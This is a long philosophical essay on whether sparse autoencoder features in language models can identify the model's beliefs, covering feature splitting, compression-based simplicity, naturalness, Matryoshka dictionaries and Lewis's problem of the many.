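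In three settings with 2,560 pairs each, 12, 41 and 70 percent passed. No pair passed when the second dictionary had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches. So some latents have effects that recur in independently trained dictionaries, and these are the best candidates for states that belong to the model. But in the setting with the fewest passes, 208 of the 512 pairs with closely matching directions and encoder weights failed, so pointing in a similar direction wasn't enough to pass.

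Li also looked for splitting. If one latent corresponds to several in the other dictionary, removing them together should reproduce the effect of removing it. Allowing groups of up to eight latents left one count of passes at 304 and raised the other two from 1,057 to 1,058 and from 1,790 to 1,795. Splitting into small groups therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the failures.

This is weaker evidence about how features split between small and large dictionaries, because the two dictionaries in each pair were the same size. Li also chose the members of each group by what they added to the activations, not by their effects on the output. Since these models process images, the results may not carry over to language models.

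### The missing test of split latents

GPT-2 small may be the best place to test whether a split matters to a model. In it, at least ten latents together represent whether the correct name came first or second. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* reports that similar latents appeared with other random seeds and other training data more often than chance would explain, so the split isn't just an accident of one training run. But that doesn't show that the model uses these latents differently from one another, and Shi and colleagues found no study that does.

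Removing the latents one at a time can't settle the question. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, show why by comparing several measures of similarity. One measure, activation similarity, is high when two latents are active on the same inputs. Another, causal similarity, is high when removing either one changes the output in the same way on the same inputs. If the rest of the model responds linearly, the two are related as follows:

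causal similarity = activation similarity × similarity of the directions' effects

Suppose a broad latent splits into three narrow ones that point in exactly the same direction, and each takes over an equal share of the broad latent's squared activity on its own set of texts. Each narrow latent has an activation similarity of √(1/3), or about 0.58, to the broad one. The narrow latents are never active together, so their activation similarity to one another is zero, and so is their causal similarity. But replacing one with another at the same strength wouldn't change the model's computation, because all three add the same direction to its activations. Three latents with different effects would also score zero if they were never active together.

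A better experiment would swap the latents. On a sentence where one position latent is active, researchers would remove it and add another latent for the same position, at the second latent's usual strength. They would repeat this for every pair, on many sentences. If the model always output the same name with about the same probability, and its later activations barely changed, the ten latents would be interchangeable and the model would have one state. If some swaps changed the answer or the later activations, at least some of the distinctions between the latents would matter.

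The experiment would need controls, because a swap can produce an activation vector the model wouldn't normally compute, and the answer might change for that reason alone. Adding an unrelated latent of the same strength would show how much disruption to expect. Adding a latent for the opposite position should make the model choose the other name. If it didn't, the intervention would probably be too weak to reveal anything.

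Cao, Do and Thai come close to this test, since Li says they check a match by replacing one latent with the other. But they match latents from different layers, so they don't compare the latents that a single feature splits into. Testing the Paris latents would require the same kind of swap, along with the added travel direction that separates a finer belief from a belief combined with a desire.

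### Does grouping by effect give one answer?

A functionalist might say that this experiment already answers the question. On this view, two latents belong in the same group if and only if swapping them never changes any effect in the role. Theories of causal abstraction make this precise by counting a coarse description as correct when changing one of its states has the same result as changing the finer states it stands for. If we require the effects to be exactly the same, there is only one way to sort a given set of latents into the largest possible groups. The model's causes and effects would then determine the level of detail, regardless of how many latents the dictionary had.

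This reply also limits which effects count. The role of B includes writing "Paris", but not the exact probability of every other word. Functionalists can ignore differences that everyday psychology ignores, just as Sophie's trainer can ignore how hard she pecks. Two latents can therefore belong to the same group even if, as a critic might object, no two latents change a model's output in exactly the same way.

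Ignoring small differences means choosing how large a difference to ignore. Suppose that three latents raise the chance of "Paris" by 10, 14 and 18 percentage points, and that we ignore differences of up to 5 points. The 14-point latent matches both others, but the 10-point and 18-point latents don't match each other. We could group the first two or the last two. The effects don't favor either grouping, so there is no longer a single answer. Li's results also depend on such a choice. In the setting where 70 percent of pairs passed, a stricter limit lowered the share to 61 percent and a looser one raised it to 75 percent.

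Grouping also has to start from an existing set of latents, so it can combine latents that are too narrow but can't divide one that mixes two states. For example, the latent for "short" had absorbed the fact that the word starts with S, and grouping latents by effect would have kept the two together. Researchers could avoid this by grouping whole activation vectors instead, but they would then need another way to find the parts of a vector that have separate effects.

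Even with exact effects and a perfect set of latents, there might be no group that fits the role of B. If the swap results in the Paris table held up after researchers added the travel direction, the quiz and travel latents would belong in different groups, because only the travel latent leads to a hotel search. Neither group would have all of B's effects, and the two together would have them all but would be too general a cause of the hotel search. A functionalist who accepts an imperfect fit could still call the combined state the belief, but one who requires a proportional cause for every clause would have to conclude that nothing in the model fits the role.

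## Can simplicity or naturalness settle it?

When two theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. A functionalist could do the same if a broad state for Paris and a narrower one for Paris in political text do equally well on causal tests. This would avoid Lewis's 1972 conclusion that a word with two equally good candidates names neither.

### Counting bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, measure simplicity by treating a dictionary as a code for sending messages. Suppose we want to send a friend a model's activation vectors, to within an agreed error. We send the latents' directions once, and then, for each token, we send which latents are active and how strongly. The best dictionary is the one that needs the fewest bits. If L latents out of D are active on a token, and stating each activity takes B bits, the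 message for that token takes at most about

L × (B + log₂D)

The term log₂D is the number of bits needed to identify a latent. A larger dictionary usually needs fewer active latents per token, but identifying each one takes more bits. The score can therefore penalize a very large dictionary, which the usual sparsity penalty does not do.

A published dictionary for GPT-2 has 25,000 latents, with 65 active per token. At 7 bits per activity, it needs 1,405 bits per token, while sending all 768 entries of the activation vector needs 5,376. A dictionary with a separate latent for every possible 128-token text would need about 2,006 bits by the formula. The paper's figure is 13,993, apparently from multiplying two terms that the formula adds. The comparison unfairly favors the published dictionary, because it explains only 93 percent of the variance and the other two methods are exact.

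Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the same idea to splitting. Suppose a model has two yes-or-no features, "Paris" and "political text", each present in 10 percent of texts. One dictionary has a latent for each feature. A second has three latents, at most one of which is active at a time: one for Paris without politics, one for politics without Paris, and one for both. Both dictionaries rebuild every vector perfectly, but the second has fewer active latents on average.

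The entropy H(p) = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the average number of bits needed to record whether an event with probability p happened. The dictionary with two latents needs H(0.1) + H(0.1), or 0.938 bits per text. If both features are present in a fraction q of texts, the dictionary with three latents needs H(0.1 − q) + H(0.1 − q) + H(q).

| Texts with both features | Two latents | Three latents | Either dictionary, coding all latents together |
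|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| 3% | 0.938 | 0.926 | 0.912 |
| 8% | 0.938 | 0.685 | 0.680 |

If the features are independent, they occur together in 1 percent of texts, and two latents score better than three. When they occur together in 3 percent of texts, three latents score better. The score therefore discourages splitting only when the features are close to independent.

Nested concepts, like dogs and labradors, allow an even shorter code. We first send whether a text is about a dog and, only if it is, whether the dog is a labrador. If 30 percent of texts are about dogs and 10 percent are about labradors, this takes 1.16 bits per text, compared with 1.19 using separate latents for labradors and for all other dogs. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the nested code is always shorter, so this way of scoring removes the incentive for absorption.

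They compared dictionaries with the same reconstruction error on images of handwritten digits, and found the shortest descriptions at an intermediate size, where the latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share. Smaller dictionaries had latents for dots and fragments, and larger ones had latents that looked like whole digits from the training data. This is encouraging because strokes are a sensible way to divide up digits, but the researchers did not look for the best dictionary size on a language model.

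### Which text, how much error, and which code?

The features in the table are the same in every row, and only the text differs. Separate latents for Paris and politics might score better on a collection of travel guides, while a latent for the combination might score better on French newspapers. A large dictionary is also easier to justify for a longer text, because we send the directions only once. If the model's beliefs depended on this score, we could change them by collecting more newspapers, without changing the model.

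The score also depends on how much error we allow. If we can ignore the difference between political and other texts about Paris, one latent is enough.

The choice of code is the most serious problem. In the middle columns of the table, each latent is coded separately, but someone who knows how often latents occur together can code them all at once. Both dictionaries then need exactly the same number of bits, as the last column shows, because we can work out either list of active latents from the other. Ayonrinde and colleagues code latents separately because they want people to be able to understand each latent on its own. That is a good reason to choose a tool, but it concerns human memory rather than how the model works.

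A standard result in coding theory seems to offer a reply. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs that produce a given set of data differ by at most a constant, however large the data. That constant is the length of a program that translates one language into the other. So if one description is shorter than another and the gap keeps growing with the data, changing the language can't reverse the ranking once there is enough data. Simplicity can therefore count against a dictionary that misses a regularity altogether.

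It does not help with Paris. A short program can convert the list of two latents into the list of three, or the reverse, so in a general-purpose language the lengths of the two descriptions also differ by at most a constant. Changing the language could then reverse which one is shorter. The gaps between the middle columns do grow with the amount of text, but the result doesn't cover coding each latent separately, which is not a general-purpose language.

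### Two real patterns in the same data

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses compression to decide whether a pattern is real. His example is a set of frames, each made of 900 black or white dots. A program made a row of black bars by printing ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, and then added random noise. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and listing the exceptions usually takes fewer. If noise has flipped one dot in ten, an efficient list takes about 422 bits. If it has flipped half of them, the list takes as many bits as the frame, so the pattern is gone. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has found it.

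More than one pattern can pass this test. Dennett imagines that Jones and Brown bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a more complicated pattern with fewer errors. Brown calls Jones's pattern a mere appearance, and Jones answers that an illusion would not have made money. Dennett thinks both patterns are real, and that the choice between them depends on how much errors matter and how much calculation a person can do.

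"Paris" and "Paris in political text" are related in much the same way. Knowing that a model is representing Paris helps us predict that it will connect the text with France, and knowing that the text is political helps us predict that it will mention ministers. Either description can save bits, so both can be real patterns in the model's activations. Dennett's test could eliminate a latent that captures no regularity, but it wasn't meant to rank latents that do.

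Dennett also describes two people who agree about everything a machine will do but take it to be two different Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers. Each description treats different parts of the machine's behavior as errors. Dennett says there is no answer to which machine it really is. Lewis had expected a complete account of a machine's mechanism to rule out a second set of states. He could object that a machine doesn't fully realize a description that treats some of its behavior as errors, but he also allowed imperfect realizations, and two of those can fit equally well.

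### Are some states more natural than others?

Lewis ranks properties by how natural they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* gives the example of green and "grue", which means either green and observed before a certain time or blue and not observed before it. Lewis holds that green is more natural than grue, regardless of people's interests. For him, the perfectly natural properties are the fundamental ones, which he expects physics to identify. Any other property is more natural the shorter and simpler its definition in terms of them.

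Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, applies this to the content of language and thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis’s Metaphysics*, he thinks our thoughts refer to some properties rather than others partly because those properties are objectively better candidates. A functionalist could say the same about the phrase "the model's belief that Paris is the capital of France". If two states fit the role equally well, the phrase would refer to the more natural one.

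The functionalist needs to rank the states themselves by naturalness, and comparing what the states are about doesn't do that. Being electrically charged is more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish, because the extra condition makes the definition longer. By the same reasoning, being about Paris is more natural than being about Paris and political, but this comparison ranks only what the two states are about.

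We could define a state of GPT-2 in terms of its activations by saying that a latent is active when a weighted sum of 768 numbers exceeds a threshold. This takes 768 weights and a threshold for any latent, so the definitions of broad and narrow latents are equally long. Ranking states by the length of their definitions may still favor a broad latent over a group of narrow ones. Defining the state in which at least one of three narrow latents is active takes three sets of weights, so a single broad latent with the same effects would be more natural.

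Even this depends on treating activations as the basic vocabulary. If the narrow Paris states were basic instead, each would have a one-word definition, and the broad state would be defined as a list of alternatives, rather like grue. Lewis rules out such a choice by starting from fundamental physics, but a definition of any latent in terms of particles and fields would be enormous. The philosopher Theodore Sider worries that many ordinary properties have only infinite definitions in such terms, which would make them all equally natural. Canonical units would be a better starting point, if a model has them, but the ranking would then depend on units that dictionaries have failed to establish.

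Some philosophers reject naturalness as a projection of human purposes onto the world. But even a functionalist who accepts naturalness can find that it gives no usable way to rank the broad latent against a narrow one.

### Variables that survive a change of concepts

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for mathematical conditions that would make a concept more than one observer's choice. A "latent" here is an unobserved variable in a statistical model, not an element of an autoencoder. In their setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two sets of observations but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses to explain the connection between the observations, only if hers meets two conditions.

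- **Mediation:** once we know the variable, neither set of observations tells us anything more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either set of observations is enough by itself to work out the variable.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container approximately meets both conditions. We can estimate it from any sizable region of the gas, and once we know it, we learn almost nothing more about the details of one region by examining a distant one.

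Wentworth and Lorell prove that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for the guarantee. Necessity follows because Bob could use either set of observations as his hidden variable, since each trivially accounts for the connection between the two sets. So Alice's variable must be a function of each set separately, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem also tolerates small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. Knowing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the first result to within about 0.12 bits.

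We can apply the conditions to an invented collection of documents, each about either Paris or Rome and either politics or travel. Either half of a document reveals its city and its subject, and the halves are otherwise unrelated. The city alone meets the redundancy condition. It fails the mediation condition because, even among documents about Paris, if one half is political, so is the other. The city and the subject together meet both conditions, so the test favors the finer concept, "Paris in political text".

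This result is weaker than it looks, though it would surprise anyone who expected naturalness to favor "Paris". Wentworth and Lorell also prove that any variable that meets the redundancy condition is a function of any variable that meets mediation. Bob can therefore work out the city too, so the broader concept also survives translation. The theorem also treats two variables as equivalent if each determines the other. A single variable with four values, one of which is "Paris and politics", is therefore equivalent to a pair of variables for city and subject. The single variable corresponds to a dictionary with a latent for each combination, and the pair corresponds to a dictionary with separate latents for cities and subjects. The theorem identifies what information the halves share, but it does not determine how to divide that information into units.

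The choice of observations matters too, because Alice and Bob have to agree on how to divide them. And some data have no variable that meets both conditions, even approximately.

### Keeping broad and narrow latents together

Another option is to train a dictionary that keeps both the broad latent and the narrow one. A Matryoshka SAE does this by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained one with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. The first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation vectors as well as they can alone, and so do the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, and the whole dictionary. The loss adds up the five reconstruction errors.

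The example of a parent feature that occurs alone in 20 percent of texts and with its child in 10 percent shows why this discourages absorption. When the smallest dictionary has only the parent's latent, the average squared error is 0.1 if that latent is active whenever the parent is present. If the latent is inactive whenever the child is present, the dictionary reconstructs neither feature in those texts, and the error rises to 0.2.

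Bussmann and colleagues compared the result with a BatchTopK dictionary, with an average of 40 latents active per token in both. They measured splitting and absorption on the task of identifying a word's first letter.

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Share of variance explained | 70% | 72% |

In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she" and names such as "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent was no longer active on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 had both a latent for female words in general and one for "Lily".

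If a language model's dictionary represented Paris in the same way, the broad latent would be active in quizzes, travel plans and political news, and the narrower latents would add what was specific to each. Because the narrower latents would only refine the broad one, the broad one would be the better candidate for B, provided that the hierarchy belongs to the model.

### Whose hierarchy is it?

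The researcher decides how many dictionaries to nest, how large each one is and how much each counts in the loss. Absorption got worse when Bussmann and colleagues gave more weight to the larger dictionaries, and also when they nested three dictionaries instead of five. With ten, absorption improved slightly, but the dictionary preserved the model's predictions less well and its latents were harder to interpret. They settled on five as a reasonable balance between these measures, but nothing in the model corresponds to that number.

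The sizes of the nested dictionaries matter because nesting protects a broad latent only if some smaller dictionary contains it without the narrower latents related to it. If "Paris" and "Paris in political text" first appear in the same nested dictionary, the usual incentives apply to both. Chanin and colleagues could avoid this problem in artificial data with one parent feature and three child features by giving the inner dictionary exactly one latent, but nobody knows the right number for a language model.

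Matryoshka autoencoders are unreliable even when the hierarchy is known. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, found that they reduced absorption in artificial data only in some runs, and in those runs they introduced negative correlations between features at the same level. In the same paper, a rival design called MP-SAE recovered the features perfectly when those at the same level were uncorrelated. But Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, found that MP-SAE had more splitting and absorption than an ordinary TopK dictionary on GPT-2 small.

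Nesting does not make the latents unique either. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't guarantee the same latents across training runs or different numbers of active latents. Other methods can also produce a small dictionary inside a large one. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) took ordinary dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and kept only the latents with the highest average squared activity. Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed the activations better, but the latents in the shortened dictionaries were easier to interpret.

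A dictionary's latents can also appear to form a hierarchy when they don't. Researchers often call one latent the parent of another if the first is active almost whenever the second is. Cao, Nhat and colleagues found that a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" counted as the parent of a latent for words like "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent was weakly active on the political words, although the two groups of words are unrelated in meaning. Another latent was active on 20 percent of tokens, had no clear meaning, and counted as the parent of most of the interpretable latents.

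The Tree SAE assigns each narrow latent to a parent and lets it be active only when the parent is. Its designers also check whether the parent's direction points toward the concept the child represents. Tree SAEs had more pairs that passed both tests than the other designs, though some pairs still failed. But the tree's shape partly reflects a training rule that keeps latents in use by moving inactive ones to parents that are active often or reconstruct poorly. A parent may therefore get many children because the autoencoder needs them there.

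Nested dictionaries preserve the model's predictions about as well as BatchTopK dictionaries do when many latents are active, despite reconstructing its activations slightly less well. This result is the best evidence that nested dictionaries match the model, and Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the nested latents may capture more of what the model uses. But the result supports the latents as a set more than the hierarchy, because the predictions depend on the sum of the latents, not on which dictionary each one belongs to.

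Researchers could test the hierarchy directly by turning down the broad Paris latent at one layer and checking whether the latent for Paris in political text weakens at later layers, then doing the reverse. If turning down the broad latent weakened the narrow one, but turning down the narrow one didn't weaken the broad one, that would be evidence that the model builds the narrow state from the broad one. If neither affected the other, the nesting would probably come from the autoencoder, not the model.

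## If nothing settles it, does the model still have beliefs?

Even after all these tests, several states might fit the role of the Paris belief equally well: the broad Paris latent from a small dictionary, the group of three narrow latents from a larger one, and a position in a subspace. Philosophers have proposed at least five responses to such ties. The responses differ on whether the model has the belief at all.

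### Which state, or whether there is one

We can be sure that a model has a belief without knowing which of its states is the belief. With language models, many people are unsure about both. Millière and Buckner describe skeptics who think that attributing beliefs to a language model is a category error, like asking what color a number is, and others who think it is at most a useful fiction. These doubts about whether models have beliefs at all don't depend on feature splitting, since a skeptic could have them even if every dictionary contained exactly the same latents.

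A tie could also be temporary if the model has canonical units that a better tool would find. The harder case is a tie that would remain even if we knew all of the model's causes and effects.

### No single occupant, so no belief

By the strict rule that Lewis favored in 1972, a tie between the three Paris candidates means that the model doesn't have the belief.

This resembles eliminativism, the view that there are no beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, eliminativists regard everyday psychology as a prescientific theory that neuroscience will overthrow, much as astronomers abandoned the celestial spheres. We might still talk about beliefs for convenience, as we do about the sun going down. But eliminativists expect that nothing in the head will fit the everyday description of a belief, whereas under the strict rule there is no belief because too many things fit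 that description.

The best objection is that the same reasoning would also rule out ordinary objects. In *Many, but almost one*, Lewis (1999) describes a cloud as a swarm of droplets that thins out gradually at the edges. Many slightly different collections of droplets are equally good candidates for being the cloud. If a tie meant that none of them was the cloud, there would be no clouds. There would also be no cats or people, since they have particles at their edges that may or may not be part of them, and Lewis calls this conclusion absurd.

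A defender of the strict rule could reply that the candidates for the cloud share nearly all their droplets, while the Paris candidates may overlap much less. But Lewis later gave up the strict rule even for "the moon of Mars", and the two moons of Mars share no parts.

A better case for denying that models have beliefs is that everyday psychology lacks the track record with them that it has with people. Lewis trusts it because people have developed it over thousands of years of watching one another, and because it correctly predicts that people will seldom behave in bizarre ways. Someone could accept everything Lewis says about people and still doubt that any state of a language model deserves to be called a belief, whether or not there is a tie.

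### A real belief with no definite occupant

Lewis's solution for clouds lets us say that the belief is real even though no particular state is definitely the belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many*, Peter Unger introduced the puzzle under that name in 1980, and Peter Geach published a similar one the same year. In Lewis's version of Geach's example, a cat called Tibbles is alone on a mat and shedding. A thousand of its hairs are so loose that it is unclear whether they are still part of the cat. There is only one cat on the mat, but there are 1,001 candidates for Tibbles: one that includes all thousand loose hairs, and a thousand that each leave out a different one.

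Lewis explains that nobody decided which candidate the word "cat" applies to. We usually don't need to decide, because most of what we say about Tibbles is true whichever candidate we choose. Similarly, someone may say that a famous architect designed Fred's house and never consider whether "house" includes the attached garage. If the architect designed the garage too, the statement is true either way.

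The method of supervaluations, which Lewis takes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, turns this into a rule. A sentence is super-true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the undecided choice, super-false if it is false on every one, and neither if it is true on some and false on others. "There is one cat on the mat" is super-true, because every choice makes exactly one candidate the cat. "The cat includes hair 17" is neither, because some acceptable choices include that hair and others don't.

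We can apply the rule to the Paris model while it answers a question about France. Suppose all three candidates are present and each fits the role well enough.

| Statement | If the broad latent is the belief | If the group of three is | If the position in a subspace is | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model believes that Paris is the capital of France | True | True | True | Super-true |
| Exactly one state of the model is this belief | True | True | True | Super-true |
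| The broad latent is this belief | True | False | False | Neither |
| A latent for French loanwords is this belief | False | False | False | Super-false |

So it is super-true that some state is the belief, but no particular state is super-truly the belief. Lewis admits that this is peculiar. He compares it to owing someone a horse without owing any particular horse, and thinks we can accept it once we understand the reason for it.

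The method only helps with statements on which all the candidates agree. Suppose the model is given a recipe that mentions Paris in passing, and the broad latent is active but none of the narrow ones are. The statement "The model's belief about Paris is active" is then true if the broad latent is the belief and false if the group of three is, so it is neither super-true nor super-false.

Supervaluation also can't show that the model has a belief. The top row of the table is true in every column only because we assumed that each candidate fits the role well enough, and it is undecided how close the fit must be. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis says it is probably indeterminate whether "dephlogisticated air", a term from the phlogiston theory, refers to oxygen or to nothing. If the Paris candidates fit their role about as loosely, it would be reasonable to add a column in which no state qualifies,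 and the top row would be false there. It would then be indeterminate whether the model has the belief, as well as which state the belief is.

The most serious objection comes from Lewis himself, who thinks supervaluation is natural only when the candidates don't differ too much. Suppose you say you are going to the bank, and someone replies that this is true whatever you meant, because your bank is right by the river. Lewis finds this reply peculiar, because the two meanings of "bank" are so different that you presumably had one of them in mind. The candidates for Tibbles differ by a few hairs at most, but a latent and a position in a subspace may differ much more.

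One possible reply is that Lewis counts sharing nearly all parts as only one way for candidates to be similar. He also applies the method to Fred's house, where the candidates differ by a whole garage. For a functionalist, similarity in causes and effects matters most. If two candidates have nearly the same causes and effects throughout the role of B, they differ little in what defines a belief. Experiments that swap one latent for another could help measure this similarity. If swapping the quiz latent for the travel latent changed where the model looked for a hotel, the two would be more like the two meanings of "bank" than like two candidates for Tibbles.

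Lewis also offers a second solution, which accepts that all 1,001 candidates are cats but counts them as one because they overlap almost completely. *Lewis vs Lewis on the problem of the many* (2014) argues against the supervaluation solution and defends this one. This solution is harder to apply to feature splitting because, as Lewis notes, a series of small differences can add up to a large one. If each increase in dictionary size turned a latent's direction by 20 degrees, always the same way, each version would have a cosine similarity of 0.94 to the next, but after four increases the similarity between the first and the last would be only 0.17.

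### One occupant for each purpose

Some functionalists might prefer to say that which state is the belief depends on the purpose. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try dictionaries of several sizes and use the one that best suits their task. They offer this as advice about choosing a tool, not as a theory of belief, but a functionalist could apply the same idea to beliefs. The belief might then be the broad latent when the purpose is to predict quiz answers, and the travel latent when it is to predict hotel searches.

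This could be as harmless as having two temperature scales. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and both readings are correct. A formula converts every reading on one scale to the other, and the warmer of two rooms always has the higher reading on both. Some pairs of dictionaries are related in a similar way. For example, we can convert a list of colors and shapes into a list of colored shapes, and back again. A small dictionary can also be like a thermometer marked only every ten degrees, which gives less detail than a finer one but doesn't contradict it.

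But dictionaries can also draw their boundaries in different places, which is better compared to the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument about translation. A linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The linguist could translate this as "rabbit", or as "undetached rabbit part" and adjust the translations of other words to fit. Quine argued that two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still conflict, in which case there would be no fact about which was right.

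According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson make a similar claim about belief. Two interpretations of a person may be equally good even though only one attributes a certain belief to them. There may then be no fact about whether the person has that belief.

The objection to making belief relative to a purpose is that belief could then depend on the observer. Suppose a model accuses the butler of lying. Researchers using one dictionary conclude that the model relied on the fact that the hotel was closed, while researchers using another conclude that it did not. No formula converts one conclusion into the other. If each conclusion is right relative to its own dictionary, a company that didn't want to find a certain belief in its model could choose a dictionary in which that belief doesn't show up.

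A relativist can reply that the researcher's choice of question doesn't make the answer a matter of opinion. Once researchers have said which effects they want to predict, experiments can show which latent predicts them best. Similarly, the distance to the station depends on where you start, but you can measure it once you have chosen a starting point.

This answer is more convincing about which state is the belief than about whether the model has the belief, since we don't ordinarily think that what someone believes depends on what others want to predict. Naming a purpose also may not always single out one dictionary. Leask and colleagues say their methods don't identify the right dictionary size for a given task.

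### The whole system as the occupant

Perhaps it was a mistake to look for a separate state for each belief. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis imagines a piece of paper that represents, among other things, that one Melbourne suburb, Collingwood, is east of another, Fitzroy. If the paper is a page of sentences, we may be able to tear off a piece that contains this fact and nothing else. If the paper is a map, any piece that shows this fact also shows others, such as that the two suburbs share a border. If a hologram of the map breaks, each piece loses detail but can still show how all the suburbs are arranged. Lewis thinks connectionist networks are like this too.

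Lewis says that if minds represent the world the way maps do, "beliefs" is a "bogus plural". People have beliefs the way they have the mumps, and nobody has a single mump. On this view, we can still say that someone turned left because they believe that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy, but we have to mean that they turned left because of a whole system of belief according to which Collingwood is east of Fitzroy. The single belief can't have a causal role of its own. Lewis thinks that everyday psychology leaves open whether minds work like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson among the other philosophers who argue that our representations are, or could be, like maps.

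On the map view, feature splitting is compatible with the model having beliefs. Cutting a map into smaller pieces doesn't change what it shows, and we had no reason to expect one piece for each fact. The view also explains how someone can believe so many things at once. A person who knows that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on, and a single map of the solar system represents all of this. Similarly, a model that represents Paris as the capital of France may not need separate states to represent that Lyon and Marseille are not the capital.

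However, the evidence from language models doesn't fit a single map very well. Moving a mountain on a map automatically changes its distance from everything else. But when researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model still didn't name it as a tower in Rome.

One reply is that a model could have several maps. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, propose that people store their beliefs in separate fragments, which can contradict one another. They use this to explain an example from Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that a certain railroad ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. A model might similarly use one map when a text starts from the tower and another when it starts from the city. But this brings back the problem of grain, because we would have to say how many maps the model has and where each one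 ends.

The map view also rules out some explanations of why a model did something. If no single belief is a cause, it makes no sense to ask whether the model accused the butler because it believed the hotel was closed or because it believed the train was discontinued. But in some experiments, removing one group of latents changes a particular answer while removing a similar group does not, which suggests that at least some causes inside a model are more separate than the map view implies.

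### Belief without an occupant

Dispositionalists deny that believing something requires any particular inner state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who comes to Earth and becomes a tax lawyer, football fan and Democratic Party activist. We know almost nothing about what is inside his head, but he behaves exactly as a person would, so it seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points.

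Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum discuss the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's version of this view. He holds that believing something means matching a certain profile of dispositions closely enough and in the right respects. Someone who believes there is bourbon in the cabinet tends to go there when they want a Manhattan, and to feel disappointed if they find only rye. Because the profile includes feelings as well as behavior, a language model that has no feelings could match it only in part.

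Schwitzgebel accepts that a person's dispositions may only partly match a belief. In one of his examples, someone reads an email that says a bridge will be closed, drives toward the bridge anyway, and remembers the email only on the way. He thinks that they partly believed the bridge was closed and partly didn't, and that there is no deeper fact to find. He could say the same about a model that answers "Paris" in a quiz but looks in Lyon when a user wants a hotel in the French capital. On this view, once we have described everything the model is disposed to do, which latent was active makes no difference to what it believes.

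Interpretationists also start from behavior, but they ask which beliefs and desires would make the best sense of it. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. If Heddy boards up the windows, makes certain phone calls and buys extra food, we can see a pattern in her actions by attributing to her the belief that a hurricane may be coming. We would miss that pattern if we described only her movements. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, describes the related problem of working out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means, given all the facts about him as a physical system.

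A functionalist can accept much of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that dispositionalism can be a special case of functionalism, one that defines a belief by its effects and ignores its causes. A functionalist who defines belief this way keeps the role of B but stops looking for a particular state to fill it.

### Starting from behavior

Friedman and Duede also argue that behavior should come first, but their argument is about method. They think researchers can answer many practical questions, such as when to trust a language model, without first settling whether it has mental states. This doesn't show that no state inside the model fills the role of a belief.

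They mainly object that researchers usually list what beliefs do and then look for an inner state that does those things, although other kinds of state could meet the same criteria. One such state is acceptance, which means treating something as settled for the purpose of acting. In an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, someone may believe that a ladder is stable but not accept that it is until they have checked, because a fall would be serious. Acceptance changes with what is at stake, whereas belief should change only with the evidence.

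We can't tell from a probe that labels "Paris is the capital of France" as true whether the model believes this or merely accepts it. We could test this by changing the stakes and the evidence separately. If the model relied on the claim in a quiz but not when a mistake would have serious consequences, it might only have accepted it. If it relied on the claim in both cases and gave it up only when it read good evidence that the capital had moved, that would look more like belief.

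Friedman and Duede compare current research on language models with neuroscience, where Krakauer and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2017. Someone who studied only an ostrich feather would never discover that birds fly. We have to notice that birds fly by flapping their wings before we can ask how feathers help. In another example, scientists had studied fish that use electric fields to sense objects in the dark by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. When they watched the fish hunt, they learned that signals from prey affect only a small area. By imitating those signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

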